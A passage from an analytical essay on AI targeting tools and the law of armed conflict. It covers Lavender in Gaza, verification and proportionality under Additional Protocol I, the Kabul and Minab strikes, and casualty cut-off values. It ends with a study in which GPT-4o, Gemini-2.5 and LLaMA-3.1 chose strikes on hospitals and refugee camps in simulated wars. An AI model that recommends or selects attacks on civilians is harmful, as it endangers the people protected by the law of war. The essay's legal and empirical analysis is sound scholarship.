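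B. said that on days without enough highly rated people, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak, the system produced 37,000 potential targets. B. also said that when the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the program began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

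The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Israeli military denied the claims the same evening. The IDF told The Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Under its directives, analysts had to examine each target independently.

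The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI centre in Israel's Unit 8200. Abraham quotes him describing a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that the unit ranked the results and set a threshold, but that people made the final decisions.

Two investigations in December 2024 support different parts of the competing accounts. Three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that Lavender did give each person a score for the likelihood of belonging to a militant group. The Post also reported that the army originally required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration. But vetting a recommendation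 from Lavender or Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours, longer than B.'s 20 seconds.

Kingsley's account is closer to the military's. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, one of them code-named Lavender, that listed the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. Some officers confirmed a suspect only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, finding his name in Lavender was enough. The military told The New York Times that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

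These descriptions may be compatible, because a database can store a model's ratings. Together, they make it likely that some form of scoring existed and that units differed widely in how much they checked, but they do not establish how often each practice occurred. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, treats the factual basis of Abraham's report as debated, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

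### What the 90 per cent could mean

If the check took place as Abraham's sources describe, the 90 per cent is the share of people selected by Lavender whom analysts judged to be affiliated with Hamas. It can't mean that the program was right about 90 per cent of everyone it rated. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so a 10 per cent error rate would have produced about 230,000 mistakes, mostly by flagging civilians as militants, but the program flagged only 37,000 people in total.

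The sample was large enough to give a useful figure. If the staff checked 300 people and found 270 affiliated with Hamas, the true rate at that threshold was probably between 86 and 93 per cent. An error rate of one in ten would mean 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 people. But the army may have reached 37,000 by using a lower threshold or a broader definition than when the staff drew the sample, in which case there could be many more mistakes.

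A made-up breakdown of the 300 shows why. Suppose 200 had very high ratings, and 196 of those were affiliated with Hamas, while the other 100 had only just passed the threshold, and 74 of those were affiliated. That makes 270 affiliated people, or 90 per cent. If the army then lowered the threshold and added 150 people, 75 of them affiliated, the overall rate would fall to 77 per cent, but the rate among the people added would be only 50 per cent.

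The figure also gives no information about militants Lavender failed to flag, because the staff sampled only people it had selected. It does not show that the ratings were calibrated either, so someone rated 90 did not necessarily have a 90 per cent chance of being a militant.

The check may also have relied on a loose definition of "affiliation". If the staff used the same definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. If 15 of the 90 "correct" cases in every 100 had been civilian employees of this kind, only 75 per cent of those selected would have been fighters. The published accounts do not include the criteria the staff used to decide who was affiliated.

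Even a correct judgement about a name could lead to the wrong person. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because the target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. Wolf treats classifying a person as a member of an armed group as a separate stage from identifying and locating that person. If the staff checked only the classification, the 90 per cent figure leaves out the kind of error that B. considered the most common. If, for example, the right man had the phone in 85 of 100 cases, both stages would be correct in 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77 per cent, of cases.

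The war may also have made the program less accurate after the check. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, and bombardment forces families to move. Changing phones and moving, two of the characteristics in the commander's book, would then fit displaced civilians as well as fighters.

Judging whether 90 per cent was good or bad also requires knowing how often analysts were wrong without the program. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and the IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had made the human-led process more accurate. Either could be right, but neither gave an error rate for analysts working alone. A fair comparison would have the program and the analysts separately assess the same people, then check both sets of answers against evidence that neither had used.

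## Deciding whether the target is lawful

An army with a perfect list of every Hamas member in Gaza would still have to decide which of them it could lawfully attack. That decision depends on legal categories as well as facts, and the First Additional Protocol sets out the main categories. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary international law, which comes from the general practice of states and binds even those that have not joined a treaty.

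### Military objectives

Article 52 sets a two-part test for buildings, vehicles and other objects. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

A tank meets the first part by its nature, and a mountain pass may meet it by its location. "Use" means what people are doing with the object now, and "purpose" means what they intend to do with it later. If the invented command post is an ordinary house, it can qualify only through use or purpose. If the officers moved out last week and the enemy has no further plans for the building, it is a civilian object again, even if the antennas are still on the roof.

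Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, point out that people often neglect the second part of the test. Their example is a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross, though it is unclear whether destroying it would make any real difference to enemy operations. A detector could correctly identify the object as a bridge on a military route, and the attack could still fail the test.

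Different rules apply to people. An attacker may target members of the enemy's armed forces, members of organised armed groups, and civilians for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Lawyers disagree about which members of armed groups are lawful targets. Schmitt and Schauss, along with many states, hold that any member is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets the law of war, includes only members with a "continuous combat function". A bookkeeper who belongs to an armed group but never fights is a lawful target under the first view and a civilian under the ICRC's, so two armies with the same accurate data could disagree about whether they may attack him.

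| Target | Why an attacker may strike it | When that stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soldier in a state's army | Membership of the armed forces | On surrender, capture or incapacitating injury, or on leaving the army |
| Member of an armed group | Membership or, for the ICRC, a continuing combat role | The same, or on leaving the group or the combat role |
| Civilian who joins the fighting | Direct participation | When the participation ends, a point that lawyers dispute |
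| Tank | Its nature | When destroying it no longer offers a military advantage |
| House containing a command post | Its present or intended military use | When that use ends and the enemy plans no other |

### Doubt and the duty to verify

Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using one for military action must presume that it is not.

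The Protocol doesn't define how much doubt triggers the presumption. Schmitt and Schauss argue that not every doubt can trigger it, because states have always attacked some targets without being certain of them. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood the rule on persons to apply only where substantial doubt remained after assessing the information reasonably available.

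Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that no other rule of the Protocol forbids attacking it. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. Wolf thinks this duty is probably also part of customary law, in both civil wars and wars between states.

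In 2015, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon dropped that position in its July 2023 update, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

The manual's rule is close to the Protocol's, but the difference in wording could still matter. Suppose one informant says the building in the example is a command post and another says a family lives there. Under the Protocol, doubt counts in favour of civilian status, so the commander would probably have to hold fire until somebody resolved the disagreement. Under the manual, a commander might argue in good faith that the first report was enough to overcome the presumption that the building is civilian. It is hard to know how often the difference changes a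 real decision, since parties to the Protocol also accept some doubt.

### Whether a high score can make a target lawful

The case against treating a high confidence score as proof of lawfulness has four premises:

1. The score may answer a factual question other than the legal one.
2. When a model classifies people, it infers membership from correlates, such as phone contacts.
3. A target's status can change after the data were collected.
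4. Verification is a duty to act, and a number can't carry out that duty.

The first premise is strongest for ordinary buildings. The 0.94 reflects how much a house resembles known command posts, while the legal test concerns what the enemy is doing with the house and what destroying it would achieve. The gap is much smaller for an enemy warship at sea because, if the label is correct, the ship is a military objective by nature and the advantage of sinking it is usually obvious. Developers could try to close the gap by training a model to predict "lawful target" directly, but the people labeling the examples would have to take a side on questions like the bookkeeper's status, and their legal opinions would affect the score without being visible in it.

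The second premise is true of people as well as software. An analyst watching a man carry a rifle towards an insurgent camp is also inferring membership, and Schmitt and Schauss note that he might be armed only to protect himself from widespread lawlessness. So the premise is a reason to ask how closely the evidence relates to the legal category, not an objection to models in particular. Firing a mortar is itself participation in the fighting, whereas frequent calls to fighters are much weaker evidence because relatives and suppliers also make them.

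The third problem comes from old information, whether a person or a program reads it, and the table above shows that it is worse for some targets than others. A soldier usually remains a soldier from one week to the next, but a house can stop being a command post in an hour. Fresh observation can largely solve this problem, so the premise describes a risk in how forces use scores rather than a flaw in every score.

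The fourth premise would still apply to a model that was accurate, up to date and trained on the right question. Suppose the score is 0.97 and a drone already overhead could watch the courtyard for ten more minutes at no risk to anyone. If the commander declines to look, it is hard to argue that the force did everything feasible. But verification has to stop at some point, and the strength of the existing evidence, including the score, can help a commander decide when, provided that someone has considered which checks remain. If ten more minutes of watching would almost never overturn a well-tested 0.97, and the officers inside are about to leave, waiting may not be feasible.

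Wolf argues that the duty to take precautions applies at every stage, including the choices people make before the program scores anyone. They first decide which groups of people the force may lawfully attack. They then choose whether to classify individuals by software, by hand or by meeting them, and which characteristics to use. The later stages are classifying people and finding them. If "changes phones often" is, in wartime, a poor sign of membership, the feasible precaution may be to remove it from the model, which an officer reviewing one name at a time can't do.

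Israel has argued that outsiders should judge its systems as part of the whole targeting process, in which officers verify targets just as they would without AI. This argument is good if the later checks are independent and thorough, but much weaker if officers only confirm that the target is a man, as Abraham's sources said of Lavender.

### When a commander should use the score

A score can't establish lawfulness alone, but a commander may still use it as evidence. Commanders already rely on informants who may lie and cameras that can miss things. Unlike most informants, a model that testers have checked for calibration under similar conditions at least has a known error rate.

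A commander may sometimes be obliged to use a program's output. Suppose analysts identify 100 houses as weapons stores, but a program's output contradicts them on 20. In past conflicts of this kind between the two, the analysts were wrong half the time. A commander who strikes all 20 should therefore expect to hit about 10 houses that are not weapons stores. If a second look would take a few minutes, attacking without one would be hard to reconcile with Article 57.

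The program in this example raises doubt. A low score more easily justifies holding a strike on a house than a high score justifies approving one, because the high score has to overcome the presumption that the house is civilian.

The obligation also depends on which tools the force has. An army doesn't break the law by lacking such a program, and if its program is untested, ignoring it may protect civilians better. But once a force has a tool that has been shown to catch mistakes quickly, not using it is hard to justify.

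### How certain the commander must be

No treaty sets a fixed percentage, and few lawyers openly defend one. It would be the simplest standard, because staff could audit it and commanders could not quietly relax it when they ran short of targets. The nearest examples, both from disputed accounts of Israeli practice, are the 90 per cent result in the Lavender sample and the range of 60 to 95 per cent that a former British officer described.

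A percentage threshold is also only as useful as the estimates that staff compare with it. Most evidence about a target, such as an informant's report, has no tested probability. If analysts have to convert that evidence into a figure, they may choose one that meets the threshold. Even a strict threshold permits many errors when a force carries out enough attacks.

Schmitt and Schauss reject a single threshold in favour of a judgement based on the whole situation. They think a fixed standard does not reflect what armed forces do or properly balance military necessity against humanity. Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, has also argued, by analogy with US law on police searches, that the information a commander needs should depend on the situation.

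A simplified calculation shows how a standard could vary with the stakes. If a commander weighs only the benefit of a correct strike against the cost of a wrong one, the break-even point is:

**Minimum probability = cost of a wrong strike ÷ (cost of a wrong strike + benefit of a correct strike)**

If a wrong strike would do four times as much harm as a correct one would do good, the minimum probability that the target is lawful is 4 ÷ 5, or 80 per cent. If the harm and good are equal, the minimum is 50 per cent, and if the good is four times the harm, it falls to 20 per cent. The commander could then bomb a house that is probably a family home. That is very hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status, so a standard that varies with the stakes seems to need a fixed minimum that applies however valuable the target is. Schmitt and Schauss present formulae of their own as a way of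 thinking about the factors, but warn against treating them as mechanical calculations. They leave it to the commander to decide when there is enough certainty.

International judges have used a standard of reasonable belief. In 2003, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo. The judges held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, in the attacker's circumstances and on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant. The Pentagon's manual similarly relies on good-faith decisions based on the information available. American forces often add stricter standards as policy, such as the "reasonable certainty" in the Joint Staff's definition of positive identification.

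This standard can cover informants' reports, images and model scores without turning them all into percentages. But it is vague, so two honest officers could disagree about whether a belief is reasonable without either being obviously wrong. In practice it also overlaps with the sliding standard. In its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, the ICRC asks for the certainty reasonably achievable in the circumstances, which include the urgency of the situation and the harm a mistake would do.

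Reasonable belief is probably the best description of the current legal standard, but a tested probability can still count against a commander under that standard. If testing shows that a program's labels are right 60 per cent of the time in towns like this one, a commander who knows that and has no other evidence would struggle to claim a reasonable belief that the house is a command post.

### Kabul, August 2021

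The US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how investigators handle the possibility that a belief about a target was reasonable but wrong. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US staff had intelligence about another attack, possibly involving a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. They followed one for about eight hours before the drone fired. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers in his car held water. The missile killed him and nine other people, including seven children.

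The car was plainly not a military objective, but whether the attack was unlawful depends on what the people who ordered it reasonably believed and whether they had done what was feasible to check. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, concluded in November 2021 that nobody had broken the law, including the law of war. He blamed confirmation bias, errors of execution and poor communication. The video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought people watching live could easily have missed the child.

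The approach dates back to at least 1948, when an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, over the destruction of much of northern Norway. He had expected a Soviet advance that did not come. The judges decided that the situation as it appeared to him could justify the destruction, even though he may have been wrong. They convicted him on other charges.

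Said's conclusion is open to question even by that test. Ahmadi had stopped at his employer's office that day, and if military staff had found out who occupied it, they would have had a strong reason to doubt the threat. An honest belief in the threat doesn't establish whether they could feasibly have found out in time. Steven Kwon, who ran the aid organisation that employed Ahmadi, called the investigation inadequate.

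By the same reasoning, an officer who approves the strike on the invented building because of the 0.94 score alone and ignores the drone overhead may have breached the duty to verify, even if the strike happens to hit a real command post.

### The Minab school

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry comes from unnamed officials directly involved in the inquiry.

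The officials said that US records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, because it had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019, a US analyst noticed changes but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Within days of the attack, Stewart and Ali noted in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that the school also had a website.

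The 90-day rule on imagery might not have caught this error, because pictures that could have corrected the record had existed for years and nobody had used them to update the building's description.

The US government has not published its findings. Stewart and Ali reported in early March that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible but had not reached a final conclusion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside the command that carried out the attack, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing, while Hegseth's advisers were telling staff that the report would not appear before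 the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The latest published official findings are therefore those of the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, from 17 September. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as a civilian object, with no evidence of military use. It concluded that the United States had failed to update its intelligence or confirm that the building was a military objective. It judged this reckless rather than merely negligent, because US forces knew of a substantial risk that they were striking a civilian object. It classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack and a war crime.

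The mission made these findings on "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. The label "indiscriminate" is also debatable, because the Protocol uses it mainly for attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and these missiles were aimed at one building. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the Protocol, so the legal case depends on customary law.

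The two accounts also differ about what the error was. The officials described an outdated record of what the building was. The mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both could be true, but the two errors require different checks. Staff could have corrected the first with old satellite images, but correcting the second would have required recent evidence of where the commander was.

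American officials have repeatedly said that the United States does not target civilians, and President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. Even if that is right, it doesn't answer the charge that the force failed to verify the target. The journalist Banafsheh Zand claimed on Fox News that the school was for the children of Revolutionary Guard naval personnel, but that doesn't answer the charge either. Those children are civilians, and their parents' jobs don't make the school a military objective.

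The timing of the two missiles could also matter, because Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. According to a picture caption published by Fox News, the reported strikes were about 40 minutes apart, which might have left time to stop the second. But a munitions specialist consulted by Stewart and Ali thought the images suggested that the school and the neighbouring compound were hit at the same time or nearly so.

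The United States largely created the time pressure itself, because it chose when to start the war. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials told the Los Angeles Times that the demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. The claim that there was no time to check is harder to accept for a fixed building on a list prepared before the war than for a target chosen by a unit under fire.

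Staff cuts raise a similar problem. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had reduced its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such a review was not mandatory, and the officials did not know whether it would have caught the mistake. A government might argue that some checks were not feasible because it no longer had the staff to do them. If lawyers accepted that argument, a state could reduce its legal duty to verify targets by cutting the staff who check them.

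There are conflicting accounts of the part AI played. The officials said that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven Smart System. The record had been entered into Maven with the wrong classification, and the site then appeared among the targets recommended for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault.

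These accounts are partly compatible. Maven may have worked as designed and passed on a bad record, while its users assumed it had checked the record. In that case, AI would be part of the cause even though no model misidentified the school.

After the attack, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times. The functions have reportedly caught some anomalies already. If they work reliably, commanders can now run this kind of check in minutes, and one who skips it will find it harder to argue that there was no time.

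## Weighing the expected civilian harm

Suppose the commander has good grounds to treat the invented building as an enemy command post. The estimate is still "5 low", with one casualty expected and an attack allowed only by day. The commander has to decide whether the harm to civilians would be excessive and whether the force could feasibly cause less.

### The proportionality rule and the duties around it

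Under the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) of the First Additional Protocol, an attacker must weigh the expected civilian deaths, civilian injuries, and damage to civilian objects, alone or combined, against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

The proportionality rule concerns the civilian harm a commander could reasonably expect, not the harm that results. A commander who reasonably expected one casualty has not broken it if the bomb kills ten. Attacking despite expecting excessive harm breaks the rule even if no civilians are there when the bomb lands. The military advantage must be "concrete and direct", which excludes vague or distant gains, such as a hope that bombing will lower enemy morale. Several states, including the United Kingdom, have declared that they judge the advantage of an attack as a whole. On that reading, the advantage of striking one of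 four bridges includes its contribution to a plan to cut off a garrison.

The Protocol does not define "excessive" or set a ratio of lives to military advantage. According to the ICRC's commentary, commanders have a fairly broad margin of judgement, which they must use with common sense and in good faith. Lawyers check a commander's decision by asking what a reasonable commander with the same information would have concluded.

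Article 57 adds duties that apply even when the expected harm is not excessive. Those planning or carrying out an attack must:

- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, as far as feasible;
- pick the target that endangers civilians least, if several would bring a similar advantage;
- warn civilians in advance if the attack may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it;
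- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive.

Staff should first look for ways to reduce the harm, then judge whether what remains is excessive. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, gave Defense Daily an example from Operation Northern Watch, the patrols he commanded over northern Iraq. Iraqi forces had placed surface-to-air missiles beside mosques, so he had his aircraft carry 500-pound bombs filled with concrete. A concrete bomb can wreck a launcher by hitting it, without an explosion that could damage the mosque.

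Forces can meet the duty to cancel only if someone keeps watching the target after the commander has approved the strike. If a minibus then stops outside the command post, the estimate is out of date. An observer has to notice the minibus, have the authority to halt the strike, and reach the aircrew in time.

### What the estimate supplies

The estimate gives the number of people nearby whom the weapon is likely to kill or injure, which is part of the expected harm. The law also counts damage to property, but a bomb that destroys a house while the family is out may add nothing to the casualty figure.

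Indirect harm is a larger gap. *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), lists harm to the infrastructure and services that civilians depend on as one of two key trends in current wars. Lawyers widely accept that an attacker must count foreseeable indirect harm, but they disagree about how far along the chain of consequences to go.

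Suppose an electricity substation stands beside the command post, and the bomb will probably disable it. The substation powers the pumps that supply water to 40,000 people. The pumps have fuel for two days and the repair would take ten days, so the town would have no piped water for eight days. But the casualty estimate would still be one. To weigh the real harm, the commander needs someone who knows what the substation supplies, how long the reserves would last, and whether repair crews could reach it.

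A single figure also doesn't show the range of possible results. An average of one casualty could describe a strike that will almost certainly hurt one person, or a strike with a 1 in 40 chance of killing 40 people in a shelter. The Protocol has no rule on whether a commander should treat the two alike. A cautious commander might well worry more about the second strike, but would need to know about the shelter to do so.

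Neither the estimate nor the confidence score measures the military advantage. The advantage of destroying the command post depends on who is inside, which operation they are directing, and how quickly another headquarters could take over. If the enemy has a reserve post that can take over in ten minutes, destroying this one may achieve very little. Software that ranks targets by importance does not determine the advantage either, because somebody chose its ranking criteria, probably before this battle.

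### Two ways to misread a low estimate

Even a very small number of expected casualties can be excessive. Suppose an enemy patrol has fixed a cheap radio relay to a farm shed. The enemy can replace it by evening and doesn't need it for any operation. The estimate is one casualty, a worker who sleeps next door, and the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) is 5, so the strike is rated "low". But one probable death or injury is hard to justify for a few hours' inconvenience to the enemy. The relay may not even qualify as a military objective, since destroying it would have to offer a definite military advantage. By contrast, ten expected casualties might not be excessive if the target were a rocket launcher about to fire on a crowded city.

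The other mistake is to stop looking for a less harmful option once the estimate is below the cut-off. Suppose the force has three ways to attack a different command post at two in the morning, again with an NCV of 5:

| Option | Casualty estimate | Chance of destroying the post with the officers inside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large bomb now | 4 | 95 per cent |
| Small bomb now | 1 | 93 per cent |
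| Small bomb in six hours, when the neighbours are at work | 0 | 60 per cent |

All three are "low". Four casualties might not be excessive for an important headquarters, so the large bomb could pass the proportionality test. But choosing it would be very hard to reconcile with the duty to minimise harm, because it is expected to cause three more casualties than the small one and is only two percentage points more likely to succeed.

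Choosing between the small bomb now and the small bomb later is harder. An attacker has to take feasible precautions, and waiting may not be feasible if the officers are directing an assault at dawn, though it probably is if nothing important depends on striking tonight.

The same duty applies to the Mosul targeting cell's practice of saving its less destructive weapons for places such as schools and mosques. A severe shortage of these weapons might make it infeasible to use them elsewhere, but habit alone would not.

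### How the cut-off value began and why the Pentagon dropped it

The non-combatant casualty cutoff value (NCV) grew out of an argument over what a drone feed showed. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, a CIA Predator found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving a house in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, then an Air Force major in charge of the Predator operations cell, told Defense Daily that a general wanted to fire, but a military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away.

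Some months later, according to Gersten, US Central Command held a conference to agree on casualty limits in advance, mainly so that commanders could answer lawyers and other critics. If the limit was six and four civilians were at risk, the commander could go ahead. On this account, the limit served from the start to permit strikes as well as restrict them, which may help explain why people mistake an estimate below it for a finding that the strike is lawful.

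The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the term NCV was in use by 2011. In the war against Islamic State, the value depended on the target. Gersten, by then a deputy commander of the campaign, says it was 30 for someone like Osama bin Laden and zero for a low-level commander. For most targets it stayed at zero until the US relaxed its rules at the end of 2016.

Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that the military dropped the NCV in 2018 because it had not proved "effective or useful", but he gave no figures.

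Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calls the NCV a "forcing mechanism". She argues that without something like it, nothing makes a force discuss, before it enters a conflict, how many civilian casualties it would accept. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, argues that airmen are too far removed from the people below and need a check. He says there is strong evidence that lower NCVs lead to less civilian harm. He may be right, but the American record does not isolate the effect, because the rules became looser during the battle for Mosul, where street fighting in a crowded city would probably have raised civilian casualties under any limit.

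Deptula objects to a value of zero because it is much stricter than the law. An attack can be lawful even if the commander is certain that civilians will die. Otherwise, he says, fighters would surround themselves with civilians to gain immunity. He also argues that delay gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. His objections are strong if zero is an absolute ban, but weaker if it only means that a more senior officer must decide.

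Whether that referral protects civilians depends on how the senior officer responds. Gersten recalls waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk about 15 casualties. He says Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". If that was typical, the referral rarely stopped a strike. It might still have reduced the harm if officers chose smaller bombs to avoid making the call. To find out, the Pentagon would have to count the requests, the refusals and the times officers changed weapons.

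Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting officer who now advises the Dutch peace organisation PAX, has a more basic objection. He questions whether a casualty limit is useful if nobody can trust the estimate that staff compare with it. When he worked on targets in Iraq in 2003, the population figures came from old census data. He prefers civilian harm mitigation, a cycle of training, planning, tracking and investigation, which he says has replaced the NCV. But the Pentagon has since moved to close the offices that did much of this work, so US forces may now lack both the NCV and most of the programme meant to improve on it.

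### The reported Israeli ceilings

The best-known casualty limits since then come from Gaza. Dorsey cites an intelligence officer in Abraham's investigation, who said that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed without special permission, even if 20 civilians would be killed. The officer said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

Kingsley's investigation for The New York Times supports the figure. It describes an order from 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in each strike. On a few occasions, senior commanders approved attacks on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians.

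The Israeli military acknowledged to The New York Times that it had changed its rules after 7 October, but said its methods had consistently followed the law. It told The Guardian that its procedures required an assessment of the advantage and the expected harm for each target. If officers did make those assessments, then 20, like the American NCV, was only the point at which the decision went to a higher authority. Abraham's source describes a different practice, in which a target below the limit needed no further thought. The accounts may describe different units or different weeks of the war.

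Comparisons with US practice suggest that the Israeli figures were unusually high. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, infers from an Israeli strike on Jabalia that Israel's tolerance for civilian casualties was several times that of the US in the war against Islamic State. According to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), US officials told Katrina Manson that Israel had not broken the laws of armed conflict. But Manson says the Israeli military accepted more casualties for each mid-ranking target than American tradition allows. The officials' legal opinion calls for some caution because they are unnamed and work for Israel's closest ally.

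A ceiling of 20 civilian deaths does not prove that any particular strike was unlawful. But killing one junior fighter rarely brings much military advantage, so a commander who expected close to 20 civilian deaths would need an unusual reason to call them proportionate. Applying one number to everyone of a given rank also makes it easy for commanders not to ask what killing a particular person would achieve at the time of the strike.

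### Whether numbers help judgement or replace it

Dorsey argues that this problem goes beyond any one ceiling. In her view, the NCV turned the tolerance for civilian deaths into a number that staff could look up, and AI extends this habit by producing more numbers faster. Proportionality depends on legal reasoning and the particular situation, which a formula cannot capture. Commanders may therefore approve a calculation without judging proportionality themselves. Drawing on conversations with senior military lawyers, Dorsey adds that the assessment is meant to be difficult because so much is at stake.

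Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy expects software to make the law more exact (*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, 2024). Legal terms such as "excessive" leave commanders wide discretion, but programmers need precise parameters, so armed forces that use AI will have to turn vague standards into specific ones. This could reduce the differences between commanders and let outsiders see which standard a force has adopted. But a precise standard can still be a bad one, such as a rule that accepts up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter.

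Numbers also make a decision easier to review afterwards. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, describes a growing gap between how commanders apply the law in combat and how courts and investigators apply it later. He points out in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* that civilian casualties alone do not prove that an attack was unlawful. A dated estimate that lists its assumptions would help a reviewer establish what the commander expected. If the file records only that the commander "considered proportionality", the reviewer has much less to examine.

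This kind of review works best if the force also compares its estimates with the results. Howard told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to measure how well one tool reduces casualties, because so many other factors affect them. Those factors don't prevent a force from checking its estimates against what happened.

How much an error in the estimate matters depends on what staff compare the estimate with. In the earlier example, the estimates were 4 casualties for the large bomb and 1 for the small one. If three times as many people live nearby as the density table assumes, the figures should be 12 and 3. The small bomb is still the better choice, because the error changes both figures by the same factor, but the large bomb's figure is now far above the cut-off of 5. A rough estimate can therefore help a commander choose the less harmful weapon, but checking an estimate against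 a fixed limit requires much more accuracy. Even an accurate estimate is not enough to decide whether the harm is excessive, because military advantage and casualties have no common unit.

Some systems supply information, such as "about 12 people are in the building", while others recommend an answer, such as "strike" or "proportionate". Dorsey's objection is strongest against systems that recommend an answer on proportionality. They need either a built-in exchange rate or a set of past decisions to imitate. Whoever sets the exchange rate makes the judgement in advance, without knowing the facts of the attack. A program that imitates past decisions learns which strikes commanders approved, and these may include strikes they should have refused.

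Systems that only supply information are easier to defend, but they can still influence a decision. If Maven ranks the ways to strike a target by time, distance and fuel but not by expected civilian harm, a large bomb could appear first. And if every option it shows is a strike, nothing prompts the commander to consider waiting.

### Testing language models on their choice of targets

Armed forces now also use language models, which can propose a course of action in fluent prose. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (October 2025), Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested which targets such models choose. Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an aerial conflict, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries over 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of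 30, from sending messages to bombing.

Half of the actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty value, averaged from three real attacks on that type of target. The value was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital.

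| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
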